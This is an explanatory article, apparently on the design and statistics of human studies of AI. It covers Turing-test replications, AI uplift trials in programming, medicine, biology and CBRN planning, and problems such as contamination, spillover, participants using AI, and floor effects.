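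Longer games may still have helped the interrogators a little. Llama and ELIZA appeared in both Prolific studies, and each scored about 10 points lower in the longer games. Neither drop is statistically significant by itself, but the two combined are (p of about 0.02, in an unplanned comparison). The evidence is weak because game length was not randomized and the two studies recruited different people. Within the 15-minute study, interrogators who exchanged more messages were no more accurate.

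The GPT results are harder to compare. GPT-5's win rate was 16 points below GPT-4.5's, but Temtsin and colleagues point out that the study can't show whether the change of model or the extra time caused the drop. If the extra time lowered GPT-5's win rate by 10 points, as it did for the other two systems, the change of model would account for only about 6 points, which could easily be due to chance.

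Jones and Bergen call the study a replication, which is fair for Llama and ELIZA, which they tested again under a longer time limit. The GPT-5 result supports the broader claim that a recent OpenAI model can pass with this persona prompt, but it isn't a second measurement of GPT-4.5. Outside researchers can't make one while OpenAI keeps that model withdrawn. Llama's result is easier to check because Meta published the model's weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run it.

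### When the model and the people both change

Models can also change during a study. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues was preparing a cybersecurity trial when the model began refusing more requests, although it was nominally the same model. If a company updates a model halfway through a three-month trial, early and late participants use different systems. Paskov and colleagues report a proposal that companies guarantee researchers access to a fixed version throughout a study.

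Results from different years wouldn't be comparable even if the model stayed the same, because people change too. Another practitioner pointed out that the same participants would perform differently six months later, simply because they would be more used to language models. Interrogators also learn what chatbots sound like.

Including an old system, such as Llama, in each new study helps separate changes in the participants from changes in the models. If Llama's win rate falls from one study to the next under the same rules, the participants have probably become better at spotting machines. If Llama's win rate stays the same and only the newest model's differs from its predecessor's, the model is more likely the cause.

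Results don't carry over to newer models in any simple way. A more capable model is not always more convincing: GPT-4o with the minimal prompt did no better than ELIZA. GPT-4.5's wins showed that a machine could beat people under these rules, and later results can't change that. But a failure applies only to the model and prompt tested, and the next release may succeed.

### Two more tests with opposite results

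Temtsin and colleagues' test was one such failure, with interrogators identifying GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games. In Segersven and Henttonen's Finnish test, interrogators did no better than chance.

| Test | Participants | Length | Model | Interrogators who were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Psychology undergraduates | Up to 5 minutes | GPT-4.5 / Llama 3.1 | 31% / 55% |
| Prolific, short | Paid online workers | Up to 5 minutes | GPT-4.5 / Llama 3.1 | 24% / 35% |
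| Prolific, long | Paid online workers | 15 minutes | GPT-5 / Llama 3.1 | 41% / 44% |
| New Zealand | University community, experts excluded | No limit, 14 minutes on average | GPT-4-Turbo | 97% |
| Finland | University's participant database | No limit, 30 to 100 minutes | ChatGPT 5.2 | 47%, with 8% undecided |

The New Zealand test was the most closely supervised. Participants sat in separate rooms on campus, practised with the chat software first and played only one game. If two of them knew each other, the team cancelled the game. GPT-4-Turbo failed by Turing's own comparison, because interrogators did far better against it than in his original game with a man and a woman, where they were right in only 16 of 37 games.

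Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain why models passed elsewhere. Their data give this little support, since interrogators who took longer were not significantly more accurate. However, interrogators chose when to stop, and those who found the decision hard may have taken longer and made more mistakes. The model also passed in the Finnish games, which were much longer.

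The prompt is a better explanation. It instructed GPT-4-Turbo to write up to two sentences in formal language, with frequent grammatical errors, while the prompts in the other tests called for slang or casual, incomplete sentences. The New Zealand prompt also instructed the model to wait before answering, but a language model can't delay its own replies because the software controls when they appear. If the software added no delay, the speed of the replies may have revealed that they came from a machine. Rerunning the test with GPT-4-Turbo and a casual prompt would show how much of the 97 percent was due to the instructions.

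To keep their own ideas about human behaviour out of the prompt, Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to the model and asked it to write the instructions. The model's instructions described a Finnish student or working adult aged 18 to 35 who hesitates, forgets details and avoids lists. The researchers added only the length-matching rule.

The researchers expected the model to do worse in Finnish than in English, because it had presumably seen less Finnish and because everyday Finnish differs markedly from the written language. Their preregistered prediction that interrogators would beat chance failed. Interrogators were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. Local knowledge misled some of them. In 23 exchanges they cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, but they were right in only 2 and wrong in 15. Shared culture helps an interrogator only if the model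 lacks it, and these interrogators underestimated how much of it the model had.

The Finnish result is much less certain than the word "passed" suggests. Excluding undecided verdicts, the 95 percent interval for accuracy runs from about 34 to 69 percent. The test had no weak-system condition, although the consistent errors about colloquial Finnish suggest that interrogators weren't just guessing. Of the 66 people who registered, only 36 finished. Their only reward was a chance to win one of four €50 gift cards, so those who stayed may have been unusually interested. Segersven and Henttonen didn't link the games to the registration data, so they can't check how finishers differed from dropouts.

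### Pay, attention and expertise

All these tests used convenience samples, meaning people the researchers could easily reach. Random assignment makes a comparison fair within such a group, but it doesn't make the group resemble the public. For most claims, this matters mainly if the people left out would have responded differently to the AI system.

Participants' motivation is one reason results might not carry over to other people. The PNAS interrogators earned nothing extra for being right. In *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) tested a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an older marketplace for paid online tasks. In their simple version, participants chatted with one partner for two minutes for a flat 50 cents. In their enhanced version, interrogators had to pass a quiz on the instructions, had five minutes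 to question a human and the model side by side, and could double their pay with a correct verdict. The human witness earned the same bonus if the interrogator was right. When the model was prompted to act human, accuracy was 44 percent in the simple version and 71 percent in the enhanced one. Without that prompt, accuracy was 68 percent in the simple version and 93 percent in the enhanced one.

The experiment doesn't show that bonuses work, because the time, format, quiz and pay all changed together. The accuracy figures also aren't comparable, because every partner in the simple version was an AI, and a participant who called everyone a machine would have been right every time. The groups had only 29 to 41 people each, and the model was tiny even by 2025 standards. To isolate the effect of money, researchers would have to offer the bonus to a random half of the interrogators and keep everything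 else the same.

Whether to recruit experts depends on the claim being tested. Temtsin and colleagues excluded computer scientists and philosophers because Turing had said in 1952 that the judges should not be experts on machines. That suits a claim about ordinary people. A claim that *nobody* can tell the machine from a person would require searching for the best interrogators, and Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting specialists in AI or psychology, or letting people practise with feedback. In all three PNAS studies, people who said they knew more about language models were no more accurate. But the participants were students and online workers, and professionals would be rare in either group, so this result is little evidence about how professionals would do.

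Experience with AI matters differently when people use it as a tool. A practitioner at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that someone who had never used a chatbot might get little help from one, but could succeed at the same task after six months of practice. Researchers can measure experience beforehand and balance it between the groups, or train everyone first. With training, the trial measures what people could do once they are used to AI, rather than what they can do with it now. Results after training may be the better guide for decisions about misuse, since an attacker has time to practise.

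Researchers can't recruit real attackers to test whether AI could help them, so they use students or professionals as stand-ins, whose motives and constraints differ from an attacker's. Cost can also be a reason to use stand-ins. One practitioner studied AI in legal work with law students because practising lawyers' time was too expensive. For the results to carry over, access to AI has to change the stand-ins' performance by about as much as it would change that of the people they represent, even if the stand-ins perform worse overall. This is hard to check, because a student may gain more than an expert from the same advice, or may fail to notice that the advice is wrong.

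### Participants who use AI

A human comparison condition needs participants who answer on their own. Researchers now have to worry about participants who consult a chatbot and about AI agents, which are programs that can operate a web browser and complete a whole study alone.

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on participants who consult a chatbot. It matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, all weekly users, with records of 712,930 study submissions. ChatGPT had helped with 1 percent of the submissions, although 68 percent of the workers had used it for at least one. Twenty-one workers accounted for 64 percent of the assisted submissions. The researchers running the studies paid for all 60 assisted submissions where the instructions had clearly banned AI and a payment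 decision was on record.

The true rate on Prolific could be higher, because the histories don't cover other chatbots, which most of these workers also used, or lower, because people who use ChatGPT every week probably rely on it more than the average worker does.

The rate of AI use also depends on the website and the task. Xu and Malkin (2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*) ran a survey with open-ended questions in mid-2025 and looked for signs of AI use, such as pasted text. They suspected it in under 10 percent of responses on Prolific and over 80 percent on MTurk. When they asked 50 Prolific workers not to use AI, they found no suspected cases, but use was already so rare there that 50 people were too few to tell whether the request worked.

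Estimates of responses by AI agents are also highest for MTurk. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, used five tests designed to catch agents, including instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read. At least one test flagged 2.4 percent of people surveyed in person, 6 percent on Prolific and 41 percent on MTurk. The difference between Prolific and the in-person group was not significant. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), a preregistered study of 5,200 respondents, found agents in 11 to 16 percent of responses on MTurk and at most 1 percent on nine other platforms. Its lead author works for Prolific, as Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* notes, but Zhang and colleagues also found a much lower rate on Prolific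 than on MTurk. Their MTurk estimate may be higher than the other study's partly because their tests could also flag people who pasted in text.

Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* that these rates are a poor guide to the future because costs are falling.

### How AI use distorts the comparison

Suppose that a share *q* of the "human" witnesses in a three-party test are passing on a chatbot's words. The measured win rate is then

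*(1 − q) × win rate against real people + q × win rate against witnesses using a chatbot*

If the borrowed text is as convincing as the tested machine, the second win rate is 50 percent, which pulls the result towards chance. If the borrowed text sounds like a typical chatbot, the tested machine will win most of those games and seem more convincing than it is.

For the PNAS studies, a worst-case calculation suggests that human witnesses' use of chatbots does not explain the main result. If GPT-4.5 was exactly as convincing as real people and won every game against a witness who used a chatbot, 51 percent of the human witnesses would have had to use one to produce its 75.5 percent win rate on Prolific. That is far above any estimate for Prolific, and the software also blocked pasting. GPT-5's 59 percent win rate is less secure. If 6 percent of the witnesses had used a chatbot, a model no more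 convincing than people could have had an expected win rate of 53 percent, and GPT-5's result is not significantly above that.

In a two-party test, human witnesses who copy from a chatbot can lower the human pass rate, which is the target for machines. If a tenth of the human witnesses in 2024 had copied from a chatbot that passed 20 percent of the time, the human pass rate would have fallen from 67 to about 62 percent, and GPT-4 would have looked closer to human. Interrogators who ask a chatbot for a verdict could also help a machine pass, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were poor judges of Turing test transcripts.

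Merely suspecting that others are using AI can also affect the results. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) describes how people may change their behaviour because they expect others to be using AI. For example, an interrogator who has heard that a website is full of bots may doubt that a human witness is human.

Supervised rooms like those in New Zealand offer the strongest protection, but they limit a study to people who can travel there. For online studies, *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* (Celebi, Exley and colleagues, 2026) recommends recruiting in two stages, with a broad first study and then a main study open only to people who gave good data in the first. This makes the sample more selective. Sehgal and colleagues found that the heaviest ChatGPT users were the most likely to use it in studies, so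 strict screening may remove the people who know chatbots best.

Any screening should happen before random assignment. More people may ask a chatbot for help in a long or tedious condition, so removing suspected AI users after assignment could unbalance the groups.

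## What should AI assistance be compared with?

An uplift trial measures how access to AI changes people's performance compared with a stated alternative, called the control condition. Choosing a different control condition can change the result even if the AI group performs the same.

Suppose 60 percent of people with an AI assistant complete a technical task. This success rate and those below are invented to illustrate how much the assistant's measured effect depends on what it is compared with.

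| Alternative | Success rate | Uplift from the AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 20% | +40 points |
| Internet search | 45% | +15 points |
| Existing specialist software | 50% | +10 points |
| An older AI model | 55% | +5 points |
| Help from a human expert | 70% | −10 points |
| The AI working alone | 75% | −15 points |

Ratios vary just as much with the comparison group. Success is three times as likely with the assistant as with no tools, but only a third more likely than with internet search. A trial report should therefore give the success rate in every group as well as the difference.

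The right comparison depends on the decision. A company that already pays for specialist software needs to know what AI adds to it, and comparing AI with no tools would exaggerate the benefit. A comparison with expert help is irrelevant to someone who can't afford an expert. Practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues described control groups ranging from people with basic internet search to people who could consult human experts. One interviewee noted that a control group always has some technology; for example, programmers had autocomplete before AI coding assistants.

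Comparing each new model only with its predecessor can hide a large cumulative change. If six successive releases each add 5 points, each trial shows an uplift of 5 points, but the total is 30. Another interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem. Including a comparison with the same baseline in every trial would reveal the total.

An "internet only" control group now needs a definition, because search engines show AI-written summaries. Some trials ban these summaries and others allow them. If the summaries help the control group, allowing them lowers the measured uplift.

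The AI-alone condition needs no participants, and it shows whether people using the AI do better or worse than the AI does by itself. In the table, people who use the assistant score 15 points higher than people who use internet search, but still lower than the AI alone.

### Programmers who won't work without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers worked on software projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. They listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. After they made these forecasts, a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI for each task.

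When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, together with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. When AI was forbidden, they could still use search engines and older kinds of autocomplete. The trial therefore measured the effect of allowing skilled programmers to use AI, compared with limiting them to their other tools.

The developers completed 246 tasks and took 19 percent longer when they were allowed to use AI. They had forecast that AI would cut the time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed the cut had been 20 percent.

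Every developer worked under both conditions, so differences in skill affected both averages about equally. The raw average time was 34 percent longer with AI, but the developers' forecasts suggest that random assignment had put slightly harder tasks in the AI condition. Adjusting for the forecasts reduced the estimated slowdown to 19 percent. The tasks were also listed in advance, so using AI could not change what the trial counted. Some earlier studies had counted lines of code, which AI can increase just by writing longer programs.

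Becker and colleagues caution against applying the result to other settings. The developers knew their projects very well, the projects were large and had strict quality standards, and the developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. AI might have sped up the same people on a small new project.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The 47 new developers took an estimated 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

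Some people refused to take part in METR's experiment because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made these problems worse.

Random assignment can't correct for tasks that never enter the trial. Suppose AI cuts the time by 10 percent on two thirds of a developer's tasks and by 50 percent on the other third. The average saving per task is about 23 percent. If the developer submits only the first kind, the measured saving will be 10 percent, which is accurate for those tasks but too low for the developer's work as a whole.

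Unfinished tasks can bias the comparison. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they abandoned the slowest ones, the average time without AI was too short and AI looked less useful than it was. Developers who ran AI agents worked on other things while they waited, so the hours they recorded for each task were hard to interpret.

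METR thinks that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence about how much. It is considering several other designs:

- Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, could persuade more people to accept the rules.
- Fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing what to submit, at the cost of some realism.
- Assigning each developer to one condition for the whole trial would remove some of the reason to hold back tasks, but anyone who dislikes working without AI would have even more reason to stay away.

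The last design also has less statistical power. With about 14 tasks per developer and an intracluster correlation of 0.1, 800 tasks would provide as much information as about 350 independent tasks. Assigning tasks within each developer avoids most of that loss.

One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested using companies' gradual product launches. If technical limits decide which customers get a new tool first, researchers can compare those customers with the ones still waiting, and nobody has to give up a tool they already have. The comparison is fair only if the early customers don't differ from the others in ways that affect the outcome.

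Asking people how much AI helps them avoids the recruitment problem. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and asked how much more value they created with AI, rather than how much faster they worked. Value and speed can differ. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of their data that they would never have built by hand, and counting the hours it would have taken by hand as time saved would exaggerate the benefit. But these answers are self-reports, and in the 2025 trial the developers' estimates were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster or slower.

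### Where medical advice gets lost

The medical trial by Bean and colleagues compared three language models with whatever people would normally use at home. This comparison is good for deciding whether the public would benefit from such a chatbot, but its meaning changes over time. If a team repeated the trial today, more of the control group might normally use a chatbot.

Each of the four groups contributed 600 answers. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people with a model. If people with a model named a relevant condition in a third of their answers, the control group would have named one in about 47 percent.

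The comparison with the control group shows that the models didn't help, but not why. The AI-alone condition suggests that the problem wasn't a lack of medical knowledge, because the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases on their own. They named one in about 69 percent of conversations with participants, who included one in fewer than 34.5 percent of their final answers. The rate therefore fell by about 26 percentage points when participants used the models, and by at least another 34 between the conversations and the final answers.

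People's failure to follow good advice only partly explains the second loss. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34 percent were relevant. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 39 percent were relevant, so they did hardly better than someone picking at random from the model's suggestions. A model that ranked its suggestions more clearly might have helped them more.

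The gap between the models alone and people using them was smaller for the choice of what to do next, such as staying at home or calling an ambulance. The models chose correctly in 56.3 percent of cases on average, and people using them in fewer than 44.2 percent. Llama 3 alone was correct in only 48.8 percent, which was not significantly better than people using it, so its users would have done little better on this question by matching the model's own choices.

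Bean and colleagues preregistered the experiment with people but added the AI-alone runs later to help explain its results. The explanation is therefore exploratory, although the drop from the AI-alone score of 94.9 percent is far too large to be due to chance.

The team also replaced 98 participants because a technical fault had stopped the models from replying. The trial therefore measured the effect of a working chatbot. Including those participants would probably have made the models look worse, so the replacements can't explain why the control group did better.

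Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a language model diagnosed only marginally better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. Doctors presumably know which symptoms to mention, so people may fail to improve on an AI for reasons other than describing the case poorly.

### The 527-team study

Some uplift trials test whether AI could help a non-expert plan an attack. The largest so far is reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The paper reports 527 "red teams", which it also describes as participants, but the group sizes it lists add up to 531.

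Participants wrote plans that nobody carried out, and experts rated the plans without knowing who had used the model. One group planned without the model on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. A second group planned only without the model, and a third only with it. The people without the model had internet access through a traditional search engine.

In its comparison with earlier studies, the paper lists itself as a randomized controlled trial, but its description of the method doesn't include a randomization procedure. It says that the team tried to give the groups roughly equal proportions of people at each level of experience with language models. The team could have done this by assigning people randomly within each level or by sorting them by hand, which could leave the groups different in motivation or ability. Until the team explains how it assigned people,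 the result is weaker evidence of cause and effect than a randomized trial would provide.

The study measures two kinds of uplift. For plans written from scratch, it compares people who had the model on the first day with people who didn't. For revised plans, it compares each person's second-day version with their first-day version. The second comparison has a serious gap because nobody revised a plan without the model, and people might have improved their plans anyway given several more hours. A group that spent the second day revising with only the internet would have separated the effect of the model from the effect of extra time.

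Gupta and colleagues count uplift as material if at least one rating meets two criteria in both comparisons: the difference is statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, and it is at least 10 percent of the rating scale. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Requiring uplift in both comparisons partly makes up for the missing second-day group, because extra time can't explain an improvement in plans written from scratch.

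The negative results in the other three domains are less certain. Each domain had roughly 45 people who started with the model and 90 who started without it. With groups of that size, a test can reliably detect a difference only if it is at least about half a standard deviation, and the correction raises that minimum. The rule also depends on whether the estimate is above the threshold, so a negative result doesn't mean that the data rule out an uplift that large.

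The paper gives no evidence that uplift becomes dangerous at a difference of 10 percent of the scale. The team chose two other thresholds after discussions with experts. One requires that at least 10 percent of model-assisted plans contain expert-level instruction, and the other that more than 70 percent involve technical instructions from the model. The thresholds for how likely a plan is to succeed come from sparse historical records. One of the radiological thresholds rests on a single case. Another, 7 percent, rests on 3 of 42 recorded plots, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2 to 19 percent.

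These additional criteria also don't measure uplift, because they apply only to plans written with the model. Plans written with a search engine would have passed too if they had reached the same level.

Amazon responded to the radiological result by changing the model's training and its content filter, and Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a follow-up test. The choice of control limits both results. The paper defines material uplift as improvement over other publicly available tools, which would include other companies' chatbots, but its control group had only a search engine. The study may therefore overstate what the model adds for someone who can already use another chatbot.

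### Five people and twenty papers

Repeated measurement can make a very small trial informative. The CORE-Bench benchmark tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from the original code and data, and the best agents now score close to 100 percent. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a small randomized experiment testing whether such an agent also saves people time.

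Five of the paper's authors tried to reproduce results from 20 papers in machine learning and the social sciences. Each attempted ten papers, five with an AI agent running GPT-5.4 and five without AI. When working without AI, they could search the web but had to avoid AI summaries. Two or three people attempted each paper, at least one with the agent and at least one without AI.

Across the 50 attempts, working without AI took 2.11 times as long as working with it (p = 0.002). This ratio probably understates the difference, because five of the 25 attempts without AI reached the three-hour limit and none of the attempts with AI did. The design achieved this precision by comparing the same people and the same papers under both conditions. If five people had worked only with AI and five others only without it, one unusually slow person could have changed the result considerably.

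More papers would not make up for having only five people. If the time that AI saves varies between people with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the average of five people will typically differ from the average for people in general by about 9 points, however many papers each attempts. With 50 people, the typical error would be about 3 points. The five also all had master's degrees in data science and experience with this kind of work, so even a precise average for people like them might not apply to other researchers.

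Repetition doesn't correct a bias that affects every attempt. The participants were running the study, so they may have wanted or expected the agent to do well, and they knew which condition they were in. The experiment also measured time rather than accuracy, because nobody had an independently verified answer for each paper. A faster reproduction is not an improvement if it contains a mistake that slower work would have caught.

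In 19 of the 25 attempts with AI, a person started the agent and it then did all the work, so for most papers the experiment compared a person with an AI working almost alone. In the medical trial, the models depended on participants to describe the case and use the advice. In this experiment, the agent could read the code and data directly, which left much less room for errors in passing information between the person and the AI.

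### When the control group uses AI

A control group that can use the internet can usually use a chatbot too. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that this makes cheating a bigger problem than in a drug trial, where patients in the control group probably can't get hold of the drug. Researchers call such cheating contamination. If access to AI matters only through its use, and the average effect of using it is the same in both groups, the measured effect is

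*(share who use AI in the AI group − share who use AI in the control group) × effect of using AI*

If using AI raises the success rate by 20 percentage points, and 90 percent of the AI group and 20 percent of the control group use it, the trial will measure an uplift of only 14 points.

Becker and colleagues checked screen recordings for this problem. Developers used AI in about 84 percent of the recorded tasks where it was allowed, and there were three violations of the ban in 54 recordings. If being allowed to use AI slowed developers by 19 percent, then by the formula, actually using it would slow them by about a quarter. But developers chose when to use AI, so this figure describes only the tasks where they chose to use it.

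To keep the control group from using AI, the practitioners suggested blocking AI websites on the network, handing out restricted laptops, or monitoring what the group does. They also suggested an amnesty at the end, in which participants can admit to using AI without losing their pay. Bonuses for good performance make a trial more realistic but also give the control group a reason to cheat.

Removing control participants who cheat by using AI, as some practitioners would, could make AI look less useful than it is. People may be more likely to cheat when they are struggling, so removing them would leave a stronger control group. Intention-to-treat analysis avoids this bias by keeping everyone in their assigned group, but the cheating still dilutes the measured uplift.

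### Spillover between the groups

People in the control group can benefit from AI without using it. In a class or an office, someone with a chatbot may pass on what they learned from it to a friend without one. The friend's outcome then depends on another person's assignment, but the potential outcomes argument for random assignment relies on the assumption that it doesn't.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends matching the unit of randomization to the way people influence each other. If students talk mainly to their classmates, researchers should assign whole classes to AI or no AI. This reduces statistical power. With 12 classes of 25 students and an intracluster correlation of 0.05, the 300 students provide about as much information as 136 independent ones. Practitioners also suggested scheduling the groups at different times or recruiting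 people who are unlikely to meet.

When one person works under both conditions, what they learn in one can spill over into the other. Someone who reproduces a paper with an AI agent will find it easier to reproduce the same paper without one. Nadgir and colleagues avoided this by giving each person a different set of papers in the two conditions. They could not stop people from learning general techniques from the agent, but they put each person's tasks in random order to limit the effect of learning.

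### When the model changes

If the AI model is updated during a trial and everyone in the AI group gets the new version at the same time, the comparison with the control group can remain fair, but the trial measures the effect of a changing system rather than one model. If only some participants get the update, people in the same group receive different treatments, and the researchers may not know who received which.

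The risk grows with the length of the trial and includes changes to safety filters and other parts of the product. If the company won't guarantee a fixed version, researchers should record the version and date of every session. They should also run both groups throughout the study. If most of the control group takes part in spring and most of the AI group in autumn, any other change between the seasons will look like an effect of AI.

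### Participants who know their group

In a drug trial, a placebo can keep patients from knowing which treatment they received. But people who have a chatbot know they have one, and their expectations can affect how they work. They might try harder because they expect to succeed, or check less carefully because they trust the AI. People in the control group might give up sooner because they feel disadvantaged.

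An experiment can also lead people to use AI more than they normally would. Some developers in METR's 2025 trial said they overused it because they were in a study about AI. AI slowed them down about as much as it slowed the developers who reported normal use, which suggests that overuse wasn't the main cause of the slowdown, but the trial was too small to settle the question.

Researchers can at least hide from graders which group produced each result. In the 527-team study, staff removed phrases such as "the LLM told me" from the plans before the experts saw them. This protects the ratings from the experts' expectations, but the participants' expectations can still affect the results.

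Whether participants' expectations are a problem depends on what the trial is meant to show. An employer who wants to know what will happen after giving staff a chatbot should include the effect of expectations, since real users will have them too. A researcher who wants to measure what the model itself contributes has to separate that from the effect of expectations. One way is to give the control group an older model and not tell any participants which model they have. This measures the newer model's advantage over the older one, so a trial that also needs to measure the total effect of AI has to include a third group without AI.

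## What can a trial show when almost nobody completes the task?

By early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 scored higher than 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It was unclear whether beginners could use such answers to do laboratory work successfully. Active Site, a research nonprofit, tested this between June and August 2025 with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. It published the results in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The trial was unusually large and carefully controlled, but only nine participants achieved the main outcome.

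### How the trial worked

Participants, most of them undergraduates, worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The laboratory supplied the equipment and materials. Staff taught safety but no techniques, so participants had to work out for themselves which methods to use. Three of the five tasks (growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) represented the skills needed to build a virus from scratch, and the main outcome was success at all three.

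The control group of 76 could use the internet, but firewalls blocked chatbots and AI search summaries, and participants were not allowed to post questions on forums. The AI group of 77 had the same access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before random assignment.

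An independent statistician used a public computer program to assign participants to groups. The program's starting numbers came from time-stamped random numbers that NIST, the US standards agency, publishes. The team had registered the time stamps in advance, so nobody could repeat the draw until the groups looked favourable. Participants knew which group they were in, but the scientists who assessed their work did not. Two couriers collected the samples under coded names, and the team mixed samples from both groups before testing them.

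Active Site registered the trial before it began and filed a detailed analysis plan later, while the analysts still didn't know who was in which group. By then the team could see that few people were succeeding. The plan replaced the registered z-test with Fisher's exact test, which is more reliable when successes are rare. After the trial, but before unblinding, the team lowered the success threshold for the virus task to a fifth of the original, to match what its own staff could achieve. The team could not tell which group these late changes would favour, so they are less suspicious than they would be if it had known the results for each group.

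The change of test mattered for the cell task. The standard z-test gives a p-value of 0.04, whereas Fisher's test gives 0.059.

### The results

Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the control group (6.6 percent) completed all three core tasks. The risk ratio (the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it) was 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Risk ratio | One-sided p |
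|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% | 0.79 | 0.759 |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 | 0.752 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 | 0.192 |
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 1.05 | 0.329 |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 | 0.290 |

These figures cover everyone who was randomly assigned, including 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions. A second planned analysis covered only the 128 who attended regularly. In that analysis, the AI group did significantly better at growing cells: 51 of 64 people succeeded, compared with 40 of 64 in the other group (p = 0.025).

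In both analyses, the AI group had 11 more successes than the other group on the cell task. The second analysis leaves out 25 people, 21 of whom had not completed that task, so the same lead is a larger share of a smaller group. The similar number of dropouts in each group (13 and 12) is reassuring, but people may have kept coming because the AI was helping them, or stopped because it wasn't, so the analysis of everyone deserves more weight. The team also did not correct for testing several tasks, and even a mild correction would leave the p-value of 0.025 above the cut-off.

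### Why nine successes carry little information

A floor effect occurs when a task is so hard that almost everyone fails, whichever group they are in. For a ratio of two success rates, the standard error on a logarithmic scale is approximately

*√(1/a + 1/b − 1/n₁ − 1/n₂)*

where *a* and *b* are the numbers of successes and *n₁* and *n₂* the sizes of the groups. For the main outcome,

*√(1/4 + 1/5 − 1/77 − 1/76) ≈ 0.65*

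The 95 percent interval therefore extends a factor of about e^(1.96 × 0.65), or 3.6, above and below the estimate. The published interval is slightly narrower because it comes from a method better suited to small counts. For the task of growing cells, with 53 and 42 successes, the factor is only 1.3.

The terms 1/4 and 1/5 account for nearly all the uncertainty, and the number of people who failed hardly affects it. If the same nine successes had come from 1,530 people instead of 153, the interval for the ratio would be no narrower.

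One more success in the AI group would have made the two success rates equal, and two more would have made the AI group's rate 18 percent higher. For a significant result, the AI group would have needed 13 successes against the control group's five, a success rate more than two and a half times as high.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains the low completion rate as the result of multiplying the chances of success at each of the three core tasks. Multiplying the control group's overall rates gives about 1 percent, or one person, but five people finished. The same people tended to succeed at more than one task, partly because participants had to make progress with the cells before they could attempt the virus. Multiplying gives the right answer if each rate after the first counts only people who succeeded at the earlier tasks. With either set of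 rates, one very hard task is enough to keep the combined rate low.

### How the plan went wrong

The team assumed success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it, at which 75 people per group would have given 90 percent power. These rates came from pilot simulations. The simulations' estimates for the control group were about right for growing cells (53 percent expected, 55 observed), but far too high for the other two core tasks, assembling DNA (58.5 percent expected, 18 observed) and producing the virus (42 percent expected, 12 observed).

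Using the control group's actual success rate of 6.6 percent, the paper estimates that the trial had about 36 percent power to detect an odds ratio of 2, which would have raised completion to about 12 percent, and 73 percent power to detect an odds ratio of 3. Unlike observed power, these figures don't depend on the trial's estimate of the effect.

Outside forecasters were too optimistic as well. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was 12 percent success without AI and 27 percent with it. The virologists were furthest off, at 30 and 40 percent, and the superforecasters were closest, at 8 and 16 percent, but the groups were too small to rank firmly.

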